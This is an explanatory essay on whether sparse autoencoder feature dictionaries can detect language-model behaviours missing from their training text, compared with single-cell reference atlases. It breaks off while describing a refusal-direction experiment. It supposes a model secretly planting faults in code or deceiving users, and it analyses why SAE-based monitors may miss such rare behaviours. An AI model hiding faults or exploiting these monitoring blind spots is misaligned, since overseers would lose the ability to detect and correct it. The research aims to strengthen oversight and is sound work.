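# Whether one fixed feature dictionary can cover behaviours it was never trained on: lessons from single-cell reference atlases

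## Feature dictionaries, cell atlases and the question they share

Language models turn every piece of text they read into long lists of numbers, and researchers have to make sense of those lists to know what a model is computing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network, helps by rewriting each list as a sum of a few entries from a large fixed collection, called the dictionary. Researchers learn the dictionary once, from one body of text, and then use it to interpret the model's lists for other text, which may contain things the dictionary has no entry for.

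Biologists who study single cells do something similar. They build large reference atlases of cells, then identify newly measured cells, such as a patient's, by placing them on the atlas. The patient may have a kind of cell that the atlas lacks, or the cells may look strange only because a different laboratory handled them. Biologists have had to deal with both problems, and their experience can suggest what to test in a language model. It can't replace those tests, because the comparison is an analogy.

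### Why activations are hard to read

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of numbers that holds what the model has computed for that token so far. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries.

Reading such a vector one entry at a time, for example by looking for the number that goes up whenever the text mentions something blue, works only occasionally. More often, a single neuron responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model seems to represent far more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a concept that the model itself represents, whether or not anybody has found it. A space of 2,304 dimensions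 has room for only 2,304 directions at exact right angles, but it has room for a great many more at nearly right angles. The model can use one of these for each feature, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, as Barez and colleagues point out, and neurons can come to respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

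Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Nothing in the network's arithmetic singles out this vector's axes, which adds a further difficulty. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same model, so there is no reason for entry number 1,107 to mean anything. If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to find the directions that carry meaning.

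### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE starts from the assumption that an activation is roughly a sum of a few feature directions, and it learns a set of directions from data. Its first half, the encoder, computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the activation, W is a learned matrix, b is a learned vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z has one number for each latent. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with a direction of its own and a strength on the given input, and on most inputs most strengths are zero. The second half, the decoder, then rebuilds the activation:

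x̂ = Dz

The columns of D are the directions of the latents, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. (Most versions also add a constant vector, the same for every input.) Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths, weighted by λ. Designers usually fix the columns of D at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

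A small example shows the purpose of the penalty. The activation is (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3, 4 and 0 rebuild the activation exactly, and so do strengths of 0, 0 and 5. The squared error is zero for both, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second. Training therefore favours the second description, which uses a single latent, provided that such inputs are common enough for training to produce that latent.

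One of the two numbers usually reported for an SAE is L0, the number of latents active on an input. For (3, 4), L0 is two in the longer description and one in the shorter. A low L0 makes an activation easier to read, because a person has fewer latents to look at. It is weak evidence of anything else, because the SAE was trained to be sparse.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces:

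explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

E is the average over the test data. A value of 0 means the SAE does no better than predicting the average activation every time, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the sum of latents leaves out.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. It comes close to a dedicated latent, one that fires for a single concept and little else.

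Explained variance is an average, so it can hide failures on rare behaviours. If a behaviour takes up one token in 100,000, its activations are of ordinary size, and the SAE fails to reproduce them at all, explained variance drops by at most about 0.00001, which is too little to notice.

### Cells, atlases and batches

A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, so counting those copies gives a picture of what the cell is doing. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts them separately for each cell, across thousands of genes at once, and produces a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. One example in *The cell as a token* (Gilpin, 2025) has 60,000 human blood cells and 16,000 genes. Each immune cell's type is identified from marker genes, which have activity characteristic of a type, such as the genes for the surface proteins CD4 and CD8. The counts are incomplete, so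 a zero can mean either that the gene was silent or that the machine missed its RNA. Lähnemann, Köster and colleagues (2020) warn against treating the two alike in *Eleven grand challenges in single-cell data science*.

A reference atlas gathers many such measurements into one integrated and usually labelled collection, with a model that places cells in a common space. The Human Cell Atlas is the best-known project. The plan for its first draft was to profile 30 to 100 million cells from adult donors and produce a "cell space" in which similar cells lie close together (Ponting, 2019, *The Human Cell Atlas*). A researcher could then place a new dataset, called the query, in that space and infer each cell's type from its neighbours. Biologists call this reference mapping when it leaves the atlas's model unchanged or nearly so.

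The plan had known gaps. The sampling aimed to catch all but the rarest cell types, those under 1%, and the first phase left out large groups of patients. Many of the people with most reason to use the atlas would therefore be studying tissue that it barely covered. Rare cell types can also matter a lot. Ponting describes two studies of the trachea that found a previously unknown cell with high activity in *CFTR*, the gene that is faulty in cystic fibrosis. For an airway atlas without that cell, it would be an out-of-reference state, meaning one that is present in the query but absent from the atlas. Cells that land in an empty part of the space might be a new type, but confirming this takes separate experiments.

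Datasets can also differ because of batch effects, which come from how the cells were measured and not from the cells themselves. If a laboratory splits one blood sample in half and sequences the halves with two different chemistries, the counts will differ even though the cells are the same, and an analyst could easily see two populations where there is one. *LLM4Cell* (2025), a survey of 58 computational methods, reports that large models still lose performance on unseen sequencing chemistries or tissue types. A new chemistry introduces a batch effect, while a new tissue is a real biological difference, but the drop in the score may look the same.

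### Three meanings of "covering" a behaviour

The claim that a dictionary covers a behaviour, such as a model quietly putting faults into code a user asked it to write, could mean at least three things.

- Coverage by reconstruction: the SAE rebuilds the activations that go with the behaviour, with little error.
- Coverage by a dedicated latent: some latent fires for the behaviour and little else, so that a person can find it, name it and watch it.
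- Coverage by detection: the dictionary has no entry for the behaviour, but some measurement makes the absence visible, such as a high reconstruction error or an unusual set of active latents.

Detection is less informative than a dedicated latent because it doesn't identify what the model is doing. It may still be enough for a safety check, since it gives a person a reason to investigate.

The toy dictionary shows that these can differ. Suppose the behaviour's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and we remove the latent for that direction. The two remaining latents, at strengths 3 and 4, still reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, so the behaviour has full coverage by reconstruction but no dedicated latent. Because the reconstruction error is zero, monitoring it would not reveal the gap.

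Something like this happens on artificial data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 features present in each. They trained four types of SAE, giving each the right number of latents and the right L0, and checked how closely the nearest latent matched each true direction. When some features were common and others rare, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, the top-k SAE, recovered 43%.

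The equal scores are worrying because explained variance alone could not distinguish a dictionary with 43% of the features from dictionaries with less than a tenth. In an easier version of the experiment, with all features equally frequent, one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match. Scores can also mislead in the other direction. On a larger artificial benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that the SAEs with the best latents were comparatively poor at reconstruction.

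All of this concerns averages over a whole dataset. Checking the error on each input separately might work better, but the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues does not settle whether it would.

### How far the comparison goes

The parts of the two systems line up roughly as follows.

| Single-cell biology | Language models |
|---|---|
| Reference atlas | Dictionary of an SAE |
| Query: a new set of cells | Activations on new text |
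| Cell type or condition | Behaviour, or the pattern of activations behind it |
| Batch effect | Change of format, such as a chat layout in place of plain prose |
| Out-of-reference state | Behaviour absent from the text that the SAE learned from |

Gilpin comes closest to drawing this comparison. He likens cells to words and genes to letters, and proposes that biologists borrow SAEs and other tools from language modelling. He also identifies the shared difficulty of telling whether a map of cells that disagrees with what biologists already know shows something new or is wrong. He doesn't compare an atlas with an SAE dictionary. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders for single cell models*, trained SAEs on two neural networks that model gene activity, Geneformer and scGPT, and called the resulting collections of more than 107,000 latents "feature atlases".

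The row on batch effects has some direct support, but only on the biological side. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that SAEs trained on three such models picked up technical signals along with biological ones, and that intervening on the latents could reduce unwanted technical effects. By analogy, one would expect an SAE on a language model to use some latents for layout and format, and an unfamiliar format to distort the feature readings even when the content is ordinary.

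The comparison breaks down in several places, and they affect how much one can borrow.

Each column in a cell atlas's table of counts is the activity of a known gene, so a biologist who finds cells in an unexpected part of the atlas can use the counts to list the genes that put them there. The axes of a model's residual stream are arbitrary and have no such names. Names come mainly from the feature dictionary itself, so when an entry is missing, the user has much less information for interpreting the activation.

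Atlases and dictionaries also differ in size and density. Gilpin puts the effective dimension of gene-expression data at around ten, even when thousands of genes are measured, so atlas models tend to place cells in small spaces where every coordinate is in use. A dictionary has tens of thousands or millions of latents, nearly all of them off at any moment. A cell type is also a region in a space, while a latent is a direction that can combine with others. An atlas model has to place an unknown cell somewhere in its small space, possibly within a known type, whereas an unknown behaviour might appear in a dictionary as an odd combination of familiar latents. A method that finds gaps in an atlas will therefore probably need rebuilding before it can find gaps in a dictionary.

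Kendiukhov concludes that biology has the ground truth that language lacks, and this is the most serious difference between the two fields. A biologist who suspects a mistake can look at marker genes or run an experiment on the cells. With language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say, nobody knows what the true features are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) concludes that one can therefore compute the true quality of an SAE only on synthetic models. The dictionary is not stable either. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents, and the rare latents vary most.

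Biology has only a partial answer key. When Ponting wrote, the Human Cell Atlas consortium had deliberately left "cell type" undefined, hoping that a definition would emerge from the data. In Kendiukhov's work, only 29–59% of the latents, depending on the layer, matched a concept in the biological databases he used. Still, researchers who work on cells can use this partial key to measure failures that those who work on language models mostly have to guess at.

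### The text a dictionary never saw

The question matters in practice because people hope to use tools like SAEs to reveal what a model's output hides, not only to study ordinary text. Barez and colleagues say that finding concealed intentions, such as deception, and verifying that a capability is absent both call for looking inside the model. An SAE can help with either job only if the absence of suspicious active latents is evidence that the intention or capability is absent.

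Whether a feature dictionary covers a behaviour depends on the data used to train it. For real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Such pages contain plenty of writing about sabotage and fraud, but they are unlikely to include the model itself deciding, midway through a long task, to hide a fault from its user. If the activations from such a decision never appear in training, they don't affect the loss, and nothing pushes the SAE to set aside a latent for them.

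A latent for the topic might serve instead. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying, power-seeking and biological weapons, but they cautioned against reading much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. More encouragingly, their dictionary was trained only on text, yet its Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired on pictures of the bridge. So a dictionary can work on a kind of data it wasn't trained on, at least for a concept that its training data contained in another form. It is harder to cover a behaviour that the training data didn't contain in any form.

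## What a fixed dictionary can express

In the narrowest sense, a fixed dictionary can almost always express a behaviour that its training text never contained, because its directions can be combined to build the behaviour's activation vectors. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, and Korznikov and colleagues gave their dictionaries for that model 73,728 latents. Any 2,304 independent directions are enough to build every vector in the space if each direction's strength can be positive or negative. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so its directions must also point to all sides of the space, which they usually will with 32 latents per dimension.

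Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has an entry for what the model is doing. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values, though they could move somewhat. These SAEs explained only about 6% less of the variance than ordinary ones. It matters more whether a few latents are enough, and whether the encoder finds them.

### A worked example

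Suppose a dictionary has only two latents. One has direction (1, 0) and fires on computer code, and the other has direction (0, 1) and fires on accidental mistakes. The model also has a feature for deliberately planting a fault in code, which points along (0.6, 0.8), but the dictionary has no latent for it. When that feature is present at strength 1, the activation is (0.6, 0.8).

If the SAE can use both latents, strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 reproduce the activation with a squared error of 0 and an L0 of 2. Someone looking at the active latents sees "code" and "mistake", which is a reasonable hint, but an innocent bug would look the same.

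If the SAE can use only one latent, the best choice is the mistake latent at strength 0.8. This leaves (0.6, 0) unexplained, a squared error of 0.36. The activation has a squared length of 1, so the reconstruction misses 36% of it. The only active latent is labelled "accidental mistake", which is the wrong concept.

With the same dictionary, a trained encoder can do worse than either. Suppose the rows of W are the two latents' directions and both offsets in b are −0.7, so that a latent fires only when its reading is above 0.7. The readings are 0.6 and 0.8, so the encoder outputs (0, 0.1). The reconstruction is also (0, 0.1), which leaves a residual of (0.6, 0.7) and a squared error of 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85. Dropping the code latent accounts for 0.36 of the error, and setting the mistake latent to 0.1 instead of 0.8 accounts for the other 0.49.

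Real encoders need thresholds, even though a threshold of 0.7 looks counterproductive here. The latents in a crowded dictionary overlap, so each one gives a small reading whenever its neighbours' features are present, which the encoder has to suppress.

### New combinations and new directions

The activation (0.6, 0.8) could also arise without a third feature. If the model had represented "code" at 0.6 and "mistake" at 0.8, the activation would be the same and the two-latent description would be correct. That would be a new combination of known features, assuming the two had never occurred together before, whereas the planted-fault feature is a new direction. We couldn't tell which had happened from this one activation.

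In a space with thousands of dimensions, a new combination of known features should usually look different from a feature the dictionary lacks. For a new combination, a good encoder would turn on the right latents at the right strengths. The error would stay low, the number of active latents (L0) would stay about where it usually is, and every label would be correct. A person who checks the labels one at a time may then find nothing odd, because only their combination is unusual.

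An SAE can only approximate a new direction using the latents it already has. A top-k SAE uses a fixed number of latents, so its error goes up. An SAE with a sparsity penalty can turn on extra latents, so its L0 may also go up. In principle, a rise in either number could be used to detect the new direction. The labels are misleading in both cases, because they belong to whichever latents point in roughly the right direction. How close the match is depends on the dictionary. If 73,728 latents had random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to a new random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, and using it alone would leave about 99% of the squared length unexplained. A real new behaviour is probably related to things the model already represents, so the unexplained share should be lower, but nobody can calculate it in advance.

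In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed set, and that the data include every combination of K features. They prove that if a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features but still describes every activation exactly, its L0 must be at least 2K on some input. In the worked example, a small case of this, each of the three features needs one latent when it occurs alone, but one of them needs two if the latent for (0.6, 0.8) is removed.

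The theorem guarantees only that L0 doubles somewhere, and real SAEs describe activations only approximately, so one can't infer that L0 will double on the particular behaviour a safety team is worried about.

The same paper illustrates why a dictionary should contain parts rather than combinations. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then need another word, "nosidewalk", and would have saved nothing. If the same pressure for economy shapes SAEs, their dictionaries should handle new combinations better than new directions.

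### When a sparse description is unique

Even with the right latents in the dictionary, a description is only useful if no other, equally short description fits the same activation. If "code" and "mistake" are both present at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). The dictionary with all three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), reproduces it exactly with strengths of 1, 1 and 0, but also with strengths of 0.25, 0 and 1.25. Both descriptions use two latents, but the second includes a planted fault that isn't there. The sparsity penalty favours this false description, because its strengths sum to 1.5, while those in the true description sum to 2.

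The theory of sparse recovery, also known as compressed sensing, gives conditions that rule this out. The usual one is the restricted isometry property. Call the list of strengths z the code. A dictionary D has the property at order s if, for some constant δ smaller than 1,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s non-zero strengths. In words, D roughly preserves the length of every sparse code, and so it can't squash one down to nothing.

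If D has this property at order 2k, each activation has at most one code with k or fewer non-zero strengths. The difference between two different codes of this kind is non-zero and has at most 2k non-zero entries. D can't send that difference to zero, so the two codes must produce different activations. The three-direction dictionary fails this test because the difference between its two codes is (0.75, 1, −1.25), which D maps to (0, 0). Random directions pass with high probability if the space has enough dimensions, but a trained dictionary isn't guaranteed to.

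Some language model activations have no unique sparse description. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which unusually large activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Each SAE they trained rebuilt that direction from a different set of latents. Of the 50 latents that mattered most in one SAE, an average of 47 had no match in a second, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance overall while missing 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 latents common to two SAEs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Researchers can therefore fix at least some of the disagreement between SAEs.

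### A trained encoder and a fresh solution

An SAE's encoder computes all the strengths in one pass, and it can get them wrong when latents overlap. Suppose three latents have directions of length 1, with a dot product of 0.5 between each pair, and only the first two are present, each at strength 1. If the encoder's rows are the latents' directions, the readings are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The third latent is absent but gets the same reading as if it alone were present at strength 1, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

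The alternative is to keep the dictionary and solve for the code afresh on every activation, by finding the z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

These are essentially the two terms of the SAE's training loss, but D now stays fixed. A standard algorithm for this is FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), which repeats the update

z ← S(q − ηDᵀ(Dq − x))

Here q is the current estimate of the code, pushed a little further in the direction of its last change. The algorithm compares the reconstruction Dq with the activation x and raises or lowers each strength according to how well its latent matches the difference. η sets the size of the step. S then moves every strength towards zero by a fixed amount and sets to zero any that would cross it. A latent activated by mistake can be turned off in a later round. In the example, the first two latents together account for the whole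 activation, which leaves nothing for the third to explain, so its strength falls to zero. The algorithm takes 100 to 300 rounds of calculation for each activation, compared with one for the encoder.

In three dimensions, an encoder with different rows could also have solved the example. Changing the rows is no longer enough when a model has more features than dimensions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-pass encoder must then make errors on some inputs, even if the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property and at most two features are active at once. This is because the readings Wx span at most as many dimensions as the activation has, and applying a threshold to each reading separately can't map them all to the correct codes in the higher-dimensional code space.

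The difference between the encoder's code and the best code is called the amortisation gap, because the work of solving the problem is done once, in training, and reused for every later input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

Researchers have tried to close the gap in language models. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes keeping a trained SAE's decoder and replacing its encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that picks latents step by step. Researchers can then compare dictionaries without differences between encoders affecting the results, and change L0 (the number of active latents) without retraining.

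O'Neill and colleagues compared three ways of encoding activations from GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent, and a second copy used it to predict where the latent would fire. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and an iterative solver. The solver's score is disappointing for the theory, although the team says it had not optimised the solver. Better encoding seems to help on a real model, but it isn't clear that an exact solution is the way to achieve it.

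### How many dimensions recovery needs

What a fixed dictionary can express depends heavily on how many dimensions the model's activations have. Linear recovery reads off each feature's strength with one fixed weighted sum of the activation's entries, as a linear probe does. Nonlinear recovery includes methods like FISTA. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that with m features in total and at most k active at once, nonlinear recovery needs on the order of k ln(m/k) dimensions, while linear recovery needs at least on the order of (k²/ln k) ln(m/k).

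Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put numbers into these formulas. For a million features with 100 active,

nonlinear: 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions

linear: (10,000 / ln 100) × ln(10,000) ≈ 20,000 dimensions

A typical model's 4,096 dimensions are plenty for the smaller requirement but far too few for the larger one. The larger requirement still applies to an SAE's encoder, because Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound holds even with offsets and a ReLU.

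I would be wrong to treat either count as exact, however, because both set an unknown constant to 1.

With the constant of 2 that Barin Pacela and colleagues use elsewhere, the nonlinear count doubles to about 1,840, which is still below Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. The linear count is also a worst case, because the method must work for every combination of 100 features.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead requires success on a typical input, with random directions. The number of dimensions then grows in proportion to k rather than k². The saving may be smaller than it sounds. For the same million features, with an error of up to 0.5 allowed in each strength, no noise and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions as sufficient, though fewer might be enough.

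Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real activation. For 4,096 dimensions and a dictionary of ten million latents, Barin Pacela and colleagues estimate that no method can guarantee recovery if more than about 185 features are active at once. More worryingly, Vompa notes that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can decode iteratively, so a model could pack its features too densely for an SAE's encoder to recover and still use them itself.

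### Testing combinations that training left out

Barin Pacela and colleagues directly tested new combinations of familiar features, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a sum of k features with random directions and with strengths between 0 and 1. During training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list, and features from the second half appeared only when feature 1 was absent. In the test, feature 1 appeared only with features from the second half.

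They measured recovery by pairing each true feature with a latent and averaging the correlations between the paired strengths, where 1 is perfect. They also trained a simple classifier on the codes to predict whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5, and measured its accuracy on the new combinations.

To test whether the task was possible, they ran FISTA with the oracle dictionary, which contains the true directions used to generate the data. Recovery was at least 0.95 and accuracy on the new combinations was about 0.97 across the whole range from 50 to 10,000 features. The SAEs mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.5 on recovery, and the classifier did not consistently do better with their codes than with the raw activations.

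More training data didn't help the SAEs. With 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, the ReLU and top-k SAEs stayed at about 0.35–0.45 as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 examples. JumpReLU, a type of SAE that learns its firing thresholds, fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. A classical method that alternates between solving for the codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with only 1,000 examples.

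Either the encoder or the dictionary could have caused these results. To find out which, Barin Pacela and colleagues froze each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery hardly changed, staying at roughly 0.15–0.4, while the classical method with its own dictionary reached about 0.75–0.95. They conclude that the main limit is the dictionary, because its directions are wrong. The lengths of the directions were not the problem, since correcting them made no difference.

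The encoder still accounts for part of the shortfall. With 5,000 features and the best penalty setting, FISTA raised recovery on a frozen dictionary from about 0.25 to 0.4, while the oracle reached about 0.95. On those figures, better encoding closes about a fifth of the shortfall, and closing the rest requires better dictionary directions.

Top-k SAEs were an exception at small sizes, as they were in the artificial experiments of Korznikov and colleagues. With 100 features, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and recovery on new combinations was about 0.87. The advantage disappeared with 5,000 features, 10 of them active. The top-k SAE then turned on about 10 latents, the right number, but only 3% of them were correct. The ReLU SAE turned on about 120, of which roughly one was correct.

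In a smaller experiment with three features in two dimensions, the SAE was trained on features 1 and 2 together and on features 2 and 3 together, then tested on features 1 and 3 together. A larger encoder recovered the training pairs almost perfectly but assigned the new pair to combinations from training. For a safety check, this is worse than a garbled reading because it makes a new input look familiar.

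### From artificial data to language models

Barin Pacela and colleagues also trained SAEs and the classical method on real activations. For Pythia-70M, a small research model with 512-dimensional activations, they trained dictionaries of 2,048 latents on 50,000 tokens of text, then tested how well the latents could be used to classify texts from eight datasets. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they used dictionaries of 16,384 latents.

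These tests can't confirm the diagnosis from the artificial data, whichever method scores higher, because nobody knows the true directions for either model. Text classification is a poor substitute for checking against those directions. On a similar test, Korznikov and colleagues got 0.72 from fully trained SAEs and 0.69 from SAEs with parts held at or near random values, so a method could sort texts by topic well with a mostly wrong dictionary. The claim that bad directions are the main limit therefore rests on artificial data, and extending it to language models is an inference.

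The artificial data are simpler than data from a language model in ways that could matter. The features add up without noise and, apart from the rule about feature 1, occur independently. Real features are often related, as "dog" is to "animal", which could make their directions harder to separate. The artificial features are also about equally common, so the experiments don't test what happens to rare ones.

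Too little training data could also explain the failures at large sizes. Most of those runs used 5,000 examples. With 10,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature appeared in only about five examples, which is few for learning a direction. The experiment with more data used only 100 features, so it doesn't show whether 100,000 examples, or the hundreds of millions of tokens that researchers use for real SAEs, would have helped at the larger sizes.

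The experiments never introduced a new direction, which is their most important limitation for behaviours outside the training data. The oracle succeeds because its dictionary contains every feature in the test. One could delete one direction from this dictionary, run FISTA on activations that contain the deleted feature, and record the error, L0 and the latents that fire in its place. This would measure the effect of a missing entry separately from the faults of a trained encoder or a badly learned dictionary.

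## Which concepts get an entry in the dictionary

A real dictionary lacks many directions at once. Training tends to leave out concepts that are rare in the SAE's training text, because a latent for a rare concept does little to lower the average loss.

### Why training favours common concepts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, calculate how much a latent is worth in a simplified setting. Every feature is either absent or present at strength 1, the features are at right angles to one another, and each latent serves a single feature. If a feature has no latent, the squared error is 1 whenever the feature appears. If it has one, the error is 0 but there is a sparsity penalty of λ. For a feature that appears on a fraction p of tokens, adding a latent therefore lowers the average loss by

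p(1 − λ)

When features differ only in p, the probability that they occur, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with N latents reaches the lowest loss by covering the N most common features and leaving out the rest.

Suppose λ is 0.1. A latent for a concept that appears once in 1,000 tokens lowers the loss by 0.0009, and a latent for one that appears once in a million tokens lowers it by 0.0000009. The loss has no term for importance, so the rarer concept would get no extra weight even if it were sabotage.

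A feature's strength also affects whether it gets an entry. The loss squares the error, so leaving out a feature that is ten times as strong adds a hundred times as much to the loss, and including a rare strong feature can reduce the loss more than including a common weak one. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens instead of a set number on each token. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes how rare features with large strengths tend to take most of the places in the batch. This would help a dangerous behaviour get an entry only if its feature happened to be strong.

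A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily add rarer concepts, because splitting a common one can also lower the loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with one. If the penalty is 0.1 for each active latent and blue squares appear once in 1,000 tokens, a "blue square" latent lowers the loss by 0.0001, about 110 times as much as the latent for the one-in-a-million concept.

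Michaud and colleagues worry that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may use many latents on a single feature if that feature takes up a curve or a surface instead of a single direction. When they trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. In one simulation with a very common feature of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. They could not tell whether real SAEs behave like this. On artificial data where the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping.

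### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Sonnet to measure how a concept's frequency affects whether it has a latent in the dictionary. To look for one, they gave the model a phrase naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any explanation.

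The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They then searched for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, while those that it rarely mentioned did not. In all three of the team's dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below

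1 / (number of alive latents)

A latent counts as alive if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and many latents in the larger dictionaries did not.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share alive | Alive latents | Even chance of a latent if the concept appears about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98% | 1 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 65% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
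| 34 million | 35% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

For 12 million alive latents, the threshold is about 83 mentions per billion tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. Even for a small model such as Gemma-2-2B, where each latent has 2,304 encoder weights and 2,304 decoder weights, that dictionary would have about 4.6 trillion weights, more than a thousand times as many as the model itself. The SAE would also need far more text, because a one-in-a-billion concept has only about a 40% chance of appearing at all in 500 million tokens, the amount that Korznikov and colleagues used.

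A concept at the threshold has an even chance of getting an entry, so the threshold isn't a sharp cutoff. The count of alive latents is also rough. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, so some of the "dead" latents may represent very rare concepts.

When the team rescaled the results by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. If common features had been taking up a growing share of the latents, the largest dictionary should have done worse than the other two. The extreme case that Michaud and colleagues describe therefore probably had not occurred at this size, at least for concepts with a one-word name.

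A combination of latents may represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The boroughs without latents may be recoverable in the same way, although someone scanning a list of labels would not find them.

The cause is also uncertain. The team trained the SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so concepts that were rare in one were usually rare in the other. Sonnet may have represented such concepts poorly, leaving the SAEs little to find. The artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues remove this possibility because they involve no language model. The features in these data had the same typical strength whether they appeared in one sample in 16 or one in 300,000, yet the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the common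 ones. Rarity in an SAE's training data is therefore enough to cause the problem, though it may not be the only cause in Sonnet.

Some researchers now design experiments on the assumption that an SAE learns the most common features in its data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial data with 16,384 features, and assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

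### The refusal experiment

Keeping the model fixed and changing the SAE's training text separates the two causes more directly. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a model with half a billion parameters. They trained two SAEs on its middle layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One used The Pile, a large collection of web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They put both kinds of text into the model's chat format, so the layout alone can't explain the difference in results.

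They estimated the model's refusal direction by averaging the activations at the end of 64 harmful requests and subtracting the average for 64 harmless ones. Earlier research had shown that removing this direction from a chat model's activations makes the model stop refusing. They therefore had a direction they knew to be important and could check a dictionary against, which researchers rarely have.

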